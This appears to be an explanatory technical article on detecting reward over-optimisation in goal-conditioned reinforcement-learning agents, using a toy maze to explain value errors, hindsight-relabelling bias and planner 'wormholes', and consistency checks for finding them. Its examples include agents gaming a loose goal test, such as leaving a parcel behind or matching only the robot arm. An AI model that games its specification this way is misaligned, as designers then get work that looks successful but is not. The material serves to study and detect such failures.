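# Detecting reward over-optimisation in learned goal-conditioned agents

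## Goal-conditioned agents and two ways their scores go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from experience which actions earn it a numerical reward. Many agents learn a single task, but a goal-conditioned agent receives a goal as part of its input, so it can perform many tasks. For example, a robot arm can move a block to whatever point on the table an operator names, and a simulated walker can cross a maze to any square. Such agents commonly choose actions using a learned estimate of how far each state is from each goal.

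Over-optimisation means pushing a measured score so far that it rises while the intended result stalls or worsens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models trained against a learned model of human preferences. In a goal-conditioned agent, the cause may be an error in the distance estimate or a goal test that fails to capture what the designer meant. Distance errors can often be detected because the distances between many states and many goals have to be consistent with one another.

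### States, goals, values and distances

A maze of eight squares is enough to define the terms. A, B, C and D run down the left column, and E, F, G and H run up the right one, so A and H are side by side at the top. A wall separates the columns, with an opening between D and E at the bottom and a one-way hatch between H and A at the top. The agent can move left through the hatch from H to A, but not right from A to H.

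A state s describes the situation at one moment, which here is just the agent's square. An action a is a move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action, given its state and its goal g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal as a yes-or-no test on states. The test may require one exact state or only some properties of the state. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step. In work on goal-reaching, the reward is usually sparse, meaning that it changes only when the agent passes the test.

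The goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) is the expected total reward for an agent that starts in s and heads for g. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The temporal distance d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, and it is infinite if no route exists. In the maze, d(A, H) is 7, while d(H, A) is 1 because of the hatch.

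Value and distance carry the same information, and Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the conversion for the two common reward conventions. Under one convention the agent earns 1 when it first reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. The best achievable value is then

V = γ^d, so d = log_γ V.

With γ = 0.9, the value of A for the goal H is 0.9^7, or 0.478. Under the other convention each step costs 1 until the agent arrives, and the discounted costs add up to

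V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), so d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V).

For the same journey this gives −(1 − 0.478)/0.1, or −5.22. Some work drops the discount, which makes the value −d, or −7 here.

| Square | Steps to H | Value, reward of 1 at H | Value, cost of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0.900 | −1.00 |
| F | 2 | 0.810 | −1.90 |
| E | 3 | 0.729 | −2.71 |
| D | 4 | 0.656 | −3.44 |
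| C | 5 | 0.590 | −4.10 |
| B | 6 | 0.531 | −4.69 |
| A | 7 | 0.478 | −5.22 |

Both formulas assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. When results are random, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) defines the value as the average of γ^T over the possible arrival times T. Taking the logarithm of that average to get a distance does not give the average number of steps. For example, a journey that takes 1 step half the time and 13 steps the other half lasts 7 steps on average, but its value converts to a distance of only 5.2.

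The conversion also magnifies errors at long range. With γ = 0.9, a value that is 0.05 too high gives a distance of 6.1 when the true distance is 7, and 22.6 when it is 30. A network may also output a value that matches no distance, such as a positive value under the cost convention. Opryshko and colleagues therefore clip values to the permitted range before converting them, and treat any predicted distance below one step as one step.

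### How the agent learns its values

A value function starts as a guess, and most methods improve it through Bellman updates, which look one step ahead. The usual form is Q(s, a, g) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where Q is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the maze, if the value of H is fixed at 1 and every other estimate starts at 0, the first round of updates gives G its value of 0.9, the second gives F 0.81, and the seventh gives A its correct value of 0.478. Larger environments need a neural network to hold the values, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the update. Since the right-hand side is itself an estimate, its errors carry over to the left-hand side. In *Transitive RL*, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) name the build-up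 of such errors over long journeys as one of the main obstacles to harder tasks. If every update in the maze were 5 per cent too high, the value at A would rise to 0.673, and H would appear to be 3.8 steps away instead of 7.

When rewards are sparse, an untrained agent has little to learn from, since it may hardly ever reach its goal by moving at random. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced as Hindsight Experience Replay, trains on a past trajectory as if the state it reached had been its goal. For example, a run that aimed for H but went from A to D in three steps becomes a successful example of reaching D. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the idea on a row of bits in which each action flips one bit and the agent has to produce a target pattern.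 A standard learner solved rows of up to 13 bits, and the same learner with relabelling solved rows of 50. Current methods draw the substitute goals from several places. In experiments by Opryshko and colleagues, two widely used algorithms took half of them from later in the same trajectory, 30 per cent from random recorded states and 20 per cent from the current state. The reward then depends only on whether the current state is the one that supplied the goal, so training does not use the benchmark's own success test.

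In offline training, the agent does not act while it learns. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an agent that learns from a fixed set of trajectories collected by an unknown earlier policy, with goals produced by relabelling states in that set. This suits robotics, healthcare and driving, where practice is expensive or dangerous, but it removes a source of correction. Suppose the learned values put A one step from H. An agent that can act will eventually try the move and hit the wall, and later updates will lower the estimate. An offline agent never receives that evidence if its recordings contain no attempt to go right from A. Park and colleagues call overestimated values a particularly severe challenge in the offline setting. One common precaution is to train the policy towards high values while penalising it for straying from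 the recorded actions.

### The intended goal, the specification and the learned value

The intended goal is the outcomes that the designer would count as success. The goal specification is the test the agent is trained to pass, such as a target state, an image, a classifier or an instruction that a model scores. The learned value is the network's estimate of how well the agent can meet the specification from a given state. The specification can fail to match the intended goal, and the learned value can be inaccurate.

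A specification can miss the intended goal by requiring too much. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) examined simulated robot tasks in which success means putting a cube in the right place. Ordinary relabelling requires the agent to reproduce the whole recorded state, including the arm's pose and velocities. Along one successful run, the distance estimate of an agent with such exact goals stayed near its maximum even as the cube arrived. This was reasonable under the specification, because the agent had still not matched the whole state, but it made the estimate of little use for the task. The paper then let a query mark which variables count as the goal. Average success on the manipulation tasks rose from 24.5 to 55.0 per cent, close to the 60.6 per cent achieved by agents trained on the official test from the start. The change made almost no difference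 in simple point mazes, where the state contains little besides the agent's position.

Over-optimisation becomes possible when some part of the chain gives scores that are too high. If the learned value function overestimates how well the agent is meeting the specification, the result is value exploitation: the agent's score rises through errors in the value function, and the agent does not reach even the specified goal. Suppose the value function contains a false shortcut between A and H, meaning that it rates them as close although no short route joins them. The value of A for the goal H is then 0.9 instead of 0.478. An agent in B that moves to the neighbouring square with the higher value will go up to A instead of to C, which has a value of 0.590. At A it pushes against the wall until time runs out. Its estimated value has risen from 0.531 to 0.9, but its true distance from H has grown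 from 6 steps to 7.

*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) reports this problem in a goal-conditioned agent with an added route planner. The planner treats remembered states as points on a map, joins them with the distances the agent's value function predicts, and searches for the shortest path. If the value function wrongly predicts that two distant states are neighbours, the search will use this "wormhole" and return a route the agent can't follow. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several value networks and combined their predictions. They found this crucial for tasks with image observations, which fits their diagnosis, although combining networks can also improve distance estimates in other ways.

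If the specification is instead too loose, the result is goal gaming, where the agent passes the test without achieving what the designer meant. For example, suppose a parcel is in A and picking it up takes one action. The designer wants the parcel in H, but the specification checks only whether the agent is there. An agent that carries the parcel arrives after 8 steps and earns 0.430. One that leaves it behind arrives after 7 and earns 0.478, so training favours leaving it behind. All of these values are correct for the test the designer wrote.

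*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with robot arms whose goals are images. One version of the reward uses a network to compress the current scene and the goal image, then measures how similar the results are. Matching the goal requires both the arm and the objects to be in the right places, but the arm is much easier to place because the agent controls it directly. The resulting policies match the arm's position and ignore the objects. This case is less clear-cut than the parcel, since similarity is a matter of degree and the agent earns only part of the reward. The same reward worked well when the goal was a body pose and the scene contained no objects. For scenes with objects, Mendonca and colleagues replaced similarity with a learned temporal distance, reasoning that an arm can change position in a few steps while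 moving an object takes longer. However, a learned distance can contain false shortcuts.

The two failures also differ in how easily a designer will notice them. The designer will notice the agent stuck in A during a trial run, because it fails the specified test. The agent that arrives in H without the parcel passes that test every time, so only someone who looks for the parcel will see the problem.

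Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this failure in learned measures to strong optimisation, which pushes a policy into regions that the measure's training data hardly covered.

### Why many goals make checks possible

A trial run needs an environment, and offline training does not provide one. Another way to look for errors is to compare an agent's values with each other, but this requires an agent with many goals. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for one fixed goal, any assignment of values to states is correct in some environment. An agent that only ever heads for H learns eight values, one for each square, and it is impossible to tell from those values alone that one of them is wrong.

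With all eight squares as possible goals, there are 64 values, and they constrain one another. Wang and colleagues prove that the correct values, once converted to distances, always form a quasimetric. This is a distance that may differ between the way there and the way back, as it does at the hatch, but obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going straight to a goal never takes longer than going through an intermediate state. Suppose that a learned table puts B one step from A, A one step from H, and B six steps from H. No maze fits those three numbers, because going from B to H through A would take two steps. Someone who has never seen the walls can find the conflict from the table alone, but cannot tell which of the three entries is wrong. If they had only the column of values for H, they would need recorded moves or a trial run to find anything wrong with the entry for A.

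## How optimisation finds the errors in a learned value function

A value function can be accurate on average and still lead an agent to choose badly. The agent picks the highest estimated value, or the shortest estimated distance, from many options, so it tends to pick options whose estimates are too optimistic. Training can add to this optimism by spreading an error from state to state, leaving estimates uncorrected where the data has gaps, or treating a lucky outcome as a reliable one. A planner that searches over subgoals can exploit all of these errors in a single search.

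### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose an agent has to choose the nearest of several subgoals, which are intermediate states on the way to its goal, and all of them are actually 20 steps away. Each learned distance has its own random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Each estimate is correct on average, but the agent acts on the smallest one, which averages 16.9 steps with 10 subgoals, 15.0 with 100 and 13.5 with 1,000. Having more subgoals to choose from doesn't help the agent, because the one it picks is still 20 steps away.

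The general rule is that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages:

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]).

*Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) uses this inequality to explain why Q-learning, the standard method built on Bellman updates with a maximum, overestimates values. An agent that estimates distances takes a minimum instead, so the same bias makes goals seem closer than they are.

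When the subgoals differ, selection can also change what the agent does. Suppose one of the n subgoals is truly 16 steps away and the others are still 20, with the same random errors as before.

| Subgoals compared | Average smallest estimate if all are 20 steps away | Chance of choosing the subgoal at 16 steps | Average true distance of the chosen subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9 | 67% | 17.3 |
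| 100 | 15.0 | 32% | 18.7 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12% | 19.5 |

As the agent compares more subgoals, the smallest estimated distance falls while the true distance of the chosen subgoal rises. This is a very simple form of over-optimisation. It depends on good subgoals being rare. If one in ten were 16 steps away however many the agent compared, a wider search would find a good one more often. It also depends on the kind of error. Normally distributed errors are seldom large, whereas a false shortcut can make a state 20 steps away look one step away, and the agent would then choose that state in almost any comparison.

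### How Bellman updates spread an error

Selection also happens during training, through the maximum in each Bellman update. Thrun and Schwartz first analysed the effect in 1993, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) restates their result. If the action values contain random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average update target is too high by up to

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1),

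where m is the number of actions. With four moves, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.054. The bias reaches this ceiling when all the actions are equally good, since any of them can then win through error alone. In 2010 van Hasselt argued that randomness in the environment can cause overestimates even when the agent stores every value separately in a table, with no neural network involved.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that an inflated value inflates the values of the states that lead to it. In the maze, suppose the network values moving right from A, the false shortcut to H, at 0.9 and nothing in training corrects it. The correct value is 0.430, because the agent stays in A and loses a step. The value of A is that of its best move, so it also becomes 0.9. The next round of updates raises B to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, when its correct value is 0.531. One round later, C rises from 0.590 to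 0.729. The spread stops at D, where the false route through A and the real route through E are both worth 0.656. An agent in B or C will now walk up to the dead end.

An equally large underestimate would have changed nothing, because the best move from A would still have been down. Underestimates do harm only when they fall on the best move. The spread also makes the error's source hard to find. Once the updates have settled, the values of B and C agree exactly with those of their neighbours, so comparing each value with that of the next recorded state reveals no error at either square.

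Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. If an agent picks the nearest of 100 subgoals that are all 20 steps away, the estimate used to choose it averages 15.0 steps, but a second, independent estimate averages 20. However, *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* points out that Double Q-learning underestimates values. The table above shows why. With 100 subgoals, an independent estimate of the chosen one averages 18.7 steps, although the best is only 16 away. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several estimates of each action and uses the lowest.

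These corrections work to the extent that the estimates have different errors. The version of Double Q-learning common with neural networks chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy, and *Deep Double Q-learning* describes this as only a partial solution. Networks that learn from the same recordings may also learn the same false shortcut. If they do, comparing them will not reveal it.

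### Errors that the data never correct

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can form when an agent cannot test the actions it overrates. Many methods train a critic network, which estimates values, together with an actor network, which chooses actions. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic overrates. The recorded training data contains few examples of those actions, so nothing lowers their values, and the next update shifts the actor further towards them.

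To measure the shift, Lin and colleagues trained one policy only to imitate the recorded actions and marked out a region meant to cover 95 per cent of its actions. That policy placed 6.8 per cent of its actions outside the region. An actor that imitated recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage placed 31.3 per cent outside, and one trained to choose actions with high estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the recorded ones, placed 16.8 per cent outside. The critics also tended to rate the outside actions more highly. This is good evidence that the actors shifted towards actions the critics rated highly, but it does not establish that the outside actions were worse.

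The same researchers then left the imitating policy unchanged and used the critic only to rank the actions it proposed. With one widely used critic, average success over 30 goal-reaching tasks rose from 47.89 to 68.49 per cent. Even plain Q-learning, which has no protection against overrating unseen actions, worked well as the critic. This suggests that much of the damage comes from letting the actor move towards the critic's errors. Ranking can still favour actions the critic overrates, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that more proposals expose the agent to more ranking errors.

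Gaps also arise between states and goals. Suppose the maze recordings contain one trajectory from A down to D and another from E up to H, but no step from D to E. For the goal H, the updates set the value of C to 0.9 times that of D, B to 0.9 times C, and A to 0.9 times B. No recorded move leaves D, so no update sets its value, and the network's output there is arbitrary. If that output is 0.9, then C, B and A settle at 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, which fit the data but are all too high. An output of 0 for D would fit equally well, and would be correct if a wall closed the opening between D and E.

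Hindsight goals from the same trajectory do not fill this gap, so many methods add random goals to learn routes that combine pieces of different trajectories. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, accept that random goals are necessary for this but warn that many of the resulting pairs are unreachable and make the policy worse. Their method trains a classifier to recognise reachable pairs, using relabelled pairs as positives and random pairs as unlabelled examples, then trains the agent more often on pairs that look reachable. It improved performance on simulated robot manipulation, by nearly 50 per cent over the baseline on one task. However, the classifier scores each pair using only its learned value, so a false shortcut would look reachable too. Other methods penalise high values on unconnected pairs.

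### Luck that looks like skill

In a random environment, hindsight relabelling can itself create overestimates. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a five-step route that always works, or try a jump that lands on the goal 10 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck somewhere else. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9^5, or 0.590, and the jump is worth 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the agent is trained only on relabelled successes, each jump that misses is relabelled with the place where it landed as its goal, so no example shows a jump missing the original goal. The estimated value of the jump rises to 0.9, and the agent prefers it to the safe route.

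*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that adding one action to any finite environment is enough to cause this bias. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Because the agent stays where it landed, the relabelled goal is always that state, and the jump always appears to have reached the goal. Training therefore converges to values that are too high for the jump, for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. In the paper's experiments, the agent learned to jump every time.

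Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabelling causes no bias if every action has a fixed result and the agent can get from any state to any other, both of which are true in the maze. The state and action then determine the next state, so knowing which goal the agent later reached adds no information about it.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the bias. Leaving out the policy's own goal and the time remaining, their formula is

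P(outcome | action, relabelled goal) = P(outcome | action) × P(goal | outcome) / P(goal | action).

The jump's true probability of landing on the goal is 0.1. Relabelling selects that goal after every such landing, but after only 10 per cent of all jumps. The ratio of these two rates is 10, and multiplying the true probability by it gives a successful landing a probability of 1 in the relabelled data.

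In practice, the training data usually keep some of the original goals, which brings back some of the failures. Schramm and colleagues give typical settings in which one update in five, or one in nine, keeps the agent's original goal. Suppose every jump aimed at the same goal and one update in nine kept it. Successes and failures would then appear equally often, and the jump would be valued at 0.45, five times its true value. It would rank below the five-step route but above a guaranteed eight-step route, which is worth 0.430.

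*USHER* corrects the bias by weighting each example. Weighting cannot restore failures that are missing from the data, so the method also trains on goals chosen independently of the trajectory. If half the examples of the jump for this goal came from goals taken from the trajectory and half from goals chosen independently, 55 per cent would be successes and 45 per cent failures. Weighting each success by 0.18 and each failure by 2 would then restore the true proportions of 10 and 90 per cent.

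Schramm and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks with random outcomes. A simulated car trained with ordinary relabelling ran red lights, while one trained with the correction waited. A simulated robot throwing a ball in occasional wind succeeded 55 per cent of the time with ordinary relabelling and 75 per cent with the correction. A wheeled robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked succeeded in simulation about 50 per cent of the time with ordinary relabelling and nearly 100 per cent with the correction. The physical robot reached 4 of 10 goals with ordinary relabelling and 6 of 10 with the correction, but this is weak support because there were only ten goals and the robot replayed actions worked out in simulation. On simulated arm tasks with fixed outcomes, the two methods performed alike, as the theory predicts.

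Other corrections have been less successful. Blier and Ollivier's own method avoids relabelling by exactly calculating the effect of reaching a goal. This removes the bias but makes updates noisier, and the method failed to learn a block-pushing task that ordinary relabelling solves easily. *ARCHER* (2018), an early attempt, gives relabelled successes a larger reward. This sped up learning in its experiments but does not supply the missing failures. Schramm and colleagues reject the proof behind Bias-Corrected HER because the proof assumes that the next state is independent of the goal, which is false when relabelling chooses the goal from what happened next.

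Agents without a learned value function can make the same mistake. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied agents that imitate whatever recorded actions preceded a desired result. In one example, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. The gamble produced a third of the recordings that earned 1. An agent that imitates those recordings gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

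Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained on recordings selected by their result can reliably achieve that result only if the selection leaves the odds of chance events in the environment unchanged. To correct the problem, they group recordings so that knowing a recording's group gives no information about how chance events turned out, then label each recording with its group's average reward. On the gambling task, this raised the average reward from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.

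### Planners search over every error at once

A policy compares the moves available in one state, whereas a planner compares whole routes through remembered states. With 1,000 remembered states, there are 999,000 ordered pairs. If one pair in 10,000 were a false shortcut, meaning that the value function rated two distant states as close, the planner's map would contain about 100 of them. Eysenbach and colleagues reported such false shortcuts and called them "wormholes".

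Ordinary errors also have a larger effect on routes, because each leg adds its own error. Suppose a planner can go through any of 100 waypoints, and every route has two legs and a true total length of 20 steps. If the estimate for each leg has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 2.83. The route with the lowest estimate then appears to take 12.9 steps on average, compared with 15.0 when the agent chose among single distances.

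One wrong distance can affect many goals. Suppose every learned distance in the maze is correct except the one from A to H, which is 1 instead of 7. A planner will then underestimate the route length for six of the 56 ordered pairs of different squares, including A to F and B to G, even though neither of those routes ends at H.

Planners also exploit lucky outcomes. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in mazes where two entrances teleport the agent to one of three exits at random. Some exits lead to areas from which it cannot reach the goal. A planner that searched for the shortest path through learned distances favoured the teleports, and its routes succeeded about 33 per cent of the time. Their alternative method scores each step by all the places it might lead, including the bad ones. On two datasets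 from the teleport maze, it averaged 91.2 per cent success, against 44.3 per cent for the same planner with ordinary distances. The method still relies on learned distances between landmarks, so its map could contain a false shortcut.

Planning can also reduce the effect of errors. When Bae and colleagues replaced their sums of short distances with single long-range estimates, success fell to 46.8 per cent, which supports their view that learned values are more reliable at short range. In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) found that searching through subgoals a few steps apart solved more problems than searching move by move in Sokoban, on Rubik's Cube and in proving inequalities. They suggest that the wider spacing lets the search "leap over" noise in the value function. For example, if each distance estimate has an error with a standard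 deviation of 2, comparing a state one step nearer the goal with one a step farther away gives the wrong order 24 per cent of the time. If the states are four steps nearer and four steps farther away, the order is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time.

In those puzzles, the program had the exact rules and discarded any subgoal it could not reach by applying them. An offline planner cannot test its routes this way.

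## Constraints that a correct goal-conditioned value function must satisfy

A designer can check an agent's learned values without trial runs by comparing them with one another and with the agent's recorded moves. Correct values satisfy several rules, so a violation reveals an error if the rule's conditions hold. The table gives the rules for an environment in which each action has a fixed result. In the formulas, s is the starting state, g is the goal, w is a waypoint, and s′ is a state reachable from s in one move.

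| Rule | Formula | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) | Learned values |
| Zero distance to oneself | d(s, s) = 0 | Learned values |
| One-step minimum | d(s, g) ≥ 1 if g is not s | Learned values |
| One-step maximum | d(s, s′) ≤ 1 | Recorded moves |
| Bellman consistency | d(s, g) = 1 + min d(s′, g) if g is not s | The result of every move from s |
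| Planning invariance | Same choice of action for g as for a waypoint on the way | The policy and a planner |
| Normalisation | Discounted visit probabilities sum to 1 | Predictions for one fixed policy |

### The triangle inequality

Take a shortest route from s to w, then a shortest route from w to g. Together they form a route from s to g that takes d(s, w) + d(w, g) steps. The shortest route from s to g can't be longer than this one, so

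d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

If either leg is impossible, the right-hand side is infinite and the rule holds automatically. The two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. In the maze, D lies on a shortest route between A and H, so 7 = 3 + 4.

For an agent that earns 1 on first reaching its goal, V = γ^d. Adding distances then means multiplying values, and a longer distance means a lower value, which gives the product form:

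V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w)V(w, g).

Wang and colleagues use undiscounted costs, where V = −d, so their version of the triangle inequality is V(s, w) + V(w, g) ≤ V(s, g). The order of the states matters in every version.

As an example, suppose an agent estimates that a room Q is 4 steps from a room P, that R is 5 steps from Q, and that R is 15 steps from P. Going through Q should take 9 steps, so the direct estimate breaks the rule by 6. At least one of the three numbers is wrong, but there are several possibilities:

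- If both legs are correct, R is at most 9 steps from P.
- If the direct estimate and the second leg are correct, Q is at least 10 steps from P.
- If the direct estimate and the first leg are correct, R is at least 11 steps from Q.

The error may also be spread over all three estimates. The overestimate of the direct distance and the underestimates of the legs must add up to at least 6 steps, so at least one estimate is off by 2 steps or more. Underestimating a leg and overestimating the direct distance can produce violations of the same size, but the agent may exploit the first error, whereas the second only makes a goal look harder to reach than it is.

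The rule can also miss estimates that are too short. Suppose the agent estimates 2 steps from P to R, although the shortest route takes 9. This estimate passes the test because 2 is less than 4 + 5, and an even shorter one would pass by a wider margin. The test can expose the error only when the path from P to R is one leg of another route. If a room Z is 3 steps beyond R, and the agent correctly estimates 12 steps from P to Z, the test reveals a conflict because 12 exceeds 2 + 3. If training had already lowered the estimate from P to Z to 5, the false estimate for R would pass again.

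A false shortcut may show up in only a few comparisons. In the earlier maze with a single false shortcut, from A to H, there are 336 ways to choose a start, a waypoint and a goal from the eight squares. Only four of them break the rule: A to G and A to F through H, and B to H and C to H through A. Testing 100 random triples would give about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. It is more efficient to test triples that have suspiciously close-looking pairs as legs.

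### Getting the scale right

Multiplying every distance by the same positive number preserves the quasimetric rules. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) uses this property to convert distances from units of time to units based on steps. It also means that the triangle inequality cannot reveal an error of scale, since halving every distance in a correct table leaves the result of every triangle comparison unchanged. Adding 3 to every distance would also satisfy the inequality, because the direct distance rises by 3 while the two legs together rise by 6.

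An agent already at its goal needs no steps, so d(s, s) must be 0 and V(s, s) must be 1. The added 3 violates this constraint, but halved distances satisfy it. An agent must act at least once to reach any other state, so every other state must be at least one step away. Halved distances violate this second constraint. In the maze, 15 of the 56 ordered pairs of different squares are one step apart, and halving would put them all at 0.5. This check requires the network's raw output, because rounding short distances up to one step, as Opryshko and colleagues do, would hide the error.

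A recorded move from s to s′ is a one-step route, so the distance from s to s′ is at most one. Together with the minimum, this puts recorded neighbours exactly one step apart. Doubling every distance violates this maximum, although it passes all the earlier tests. Repeated use of the triangle inequality extends the maximum to longer recordings, so if a trajectory went from one state to another in 12 steps, the distance from the first to the second is at most 12. This test detects only distances that are too long, so it always misses false shortcuts, where the learned distance is too short.

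If a designer knows every possible move, these rules are enough to calculate all the values. Park and colleagues describe an update that sets V(s, s) to 1, sets the value of each pair joined by one move to γ, and replaces every other value with the largest product V(s, w)V(w, g) over all waypoints w. Repeating this update produces the correct values. In the maze, if all values start at zero, three rounds would be enough after the one-step values are set, because each round doubles the distance covered. An offline agent does not have a complete list of moves, so it cannot tell whether two states with no recorded move between them are one step apart.

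Each rule has exceptions that could cause a false alarm:

- **The one-step maximum** can fail when outcomes are random. The earlier jump that succeeds 10 per cent of the time is worth 0.09, but a single lucky landing in the recordings would make the rule demand at least 0.9.
- **The one-step minimum** assumes that different states are really different. Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, point out that robots often store a rotation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and that two different quaternions can describe the same rotation. The correct distance between them is zero.
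- **Zero distance to oneself** assumes that the task ends at the goal or that the agent can stay there. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that continue after the agent arrives and cost 1 for every step spent away from the goal. Suppose an aircraft cannot hover and returns to its goal every fourth step. With γ = 0.9, its value at the goal is −7.09 instead of 0.

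Liu and colleagues use the broader term quasipseudometric for a distance that may be zero between different states. To represent a state with a non-zero self-value, they add a copy of the state to serve as the goal.

### Bellman consistency

A shortest route starts with one move, and the rest of it must be a shortest route from the state where that move leads. For any goal other than s, this gives

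d(s, g) = 1 + min d(s′, g),

where the minimum covers every move available in s. In values, V(s, g) = γ max V(s′, g).

The equation imposes two constraints. First, no move can bring the agent more than one step closer to its goal, so d(s, g) ≤ 1 + d(s′, g) for every recorded move. This is the triangle inequality with s′ as the waypoint, and Wang and colleagues note that Bellman updates partly enforce the triangle inequality in this way. Second, some move must bring the agent exactly one step closer.

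A false shortcut can violate the second constraint. If the value function puts A one step from H, some move from A must end in H. Moving down leads to B, and every other move from A hits a wall, so the distance must be wrong. Unlike a violation of the triangle inequality, this identifies the faulty entry. The test also works when the error has spread to B and C, because the value of A still fails it. However, the test needs the result of every move from A. If the recordings contain no attempt to move right from A, a tester cannot rule out that this move leads to H.

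When outcomes are random, the equation holds on average but not for each recorded move. A successful jump gives an estimate of 0.9 and a miss gives 0, so comparing the correct value of 0.09 with any single recording would raise a false alarm.

### Planning invariance

If an agent already chooses well, sending it to its goal by way of a waypoint should not help. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this planning invariance and define it as

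π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w),

where π(a | s, g) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s when its goal is g, and w is the waypoint that a planner proposes. Their planner chooses the waypoint with the smallest d(s, w) + d(w, g). If w lies on a shortest route to g, the first move of a shortest route to w also starts a shortest route to g. Myers and colleagues prove that an agent choosing actions by a quasimetric can always satisfy the definition when the planner uses the same quasimetric.

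When two routes are equally short, a correct agent can make different moves depending on whether it is given the final goal or a waypoint. In the maze, H is four steps from D whether the agent goes left through the hatch or down the right column. The agent may go left when its goal is D but down when the planner proposes F as a waypoint. A tester should therefore compare how far each move leaves the agent from its target, not whether the moves are identical. With access to the environment, the simplest test is to run the agent with and without waypoints. If waypoints raise its success rate, the agent is choosing badly when it aims for distant goals directly.

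Planning invariance is necessary for an optimal policy but does not prove that a policy is optimal. An agent that always moves up satisfies the definition because it chooses the same action for every goal. An agent can also satisfy it by sharing an error with the planner. If both use a false shortcut from A to H, the agent in B goes up towards A when its goal is H. The planner proposes A as the waypoint, and the agent also goes up when directed to A.

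Myers and colleagues also prove that if an agent acts on a quasimetric and chooses optimally for every pair of states within some fixed distance, it chooses optimally for every longer journey. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the agent chooses correctly. A long-range mistake by such an agent must therefore come from a mistake at short range. The quasimetric itself defines these distances, so a false shortcut breaks the condition by making a remote goal count as nearby. In practice, Myers and colleagues expect the success rate to fall somewhat with each doubling. If each doubling kept 90 per cent of the success rate, the rate for goals 32 times farther away would be 59 per cent of the original.

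### Normalisation

Suppose an agent follows one fixed policy, and an observer stops it at a random moment, with earlier moments more likely than later ones. The chance of finding the agent in state g is its discounted visit probability:

p(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k P(the agent is in g after k steps),

where the sum starts at k = 0. The weights (1 − γ)γ^k add up to 1, and the agent is always in exactly one state, so the probabilities of all states must also add up to 1. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, use such probabilities to treat goal-reaching as a problem of predicting future states. If the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in g, its value is p(g | s) divided by 1 − γ.

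For an agent that walks from A to H and then stays there, with γ = 0.9, the probability is 0.1 for A, 0.09 for B and so on down to 0.053 for G, and the remaining 0.478 for H. If a network raised the probability of H to 0.9 and got the others right, the total would be 1.42 instead of 1. A tester could find this error without knowing anything about the maze, but would miss errors that cancel out.

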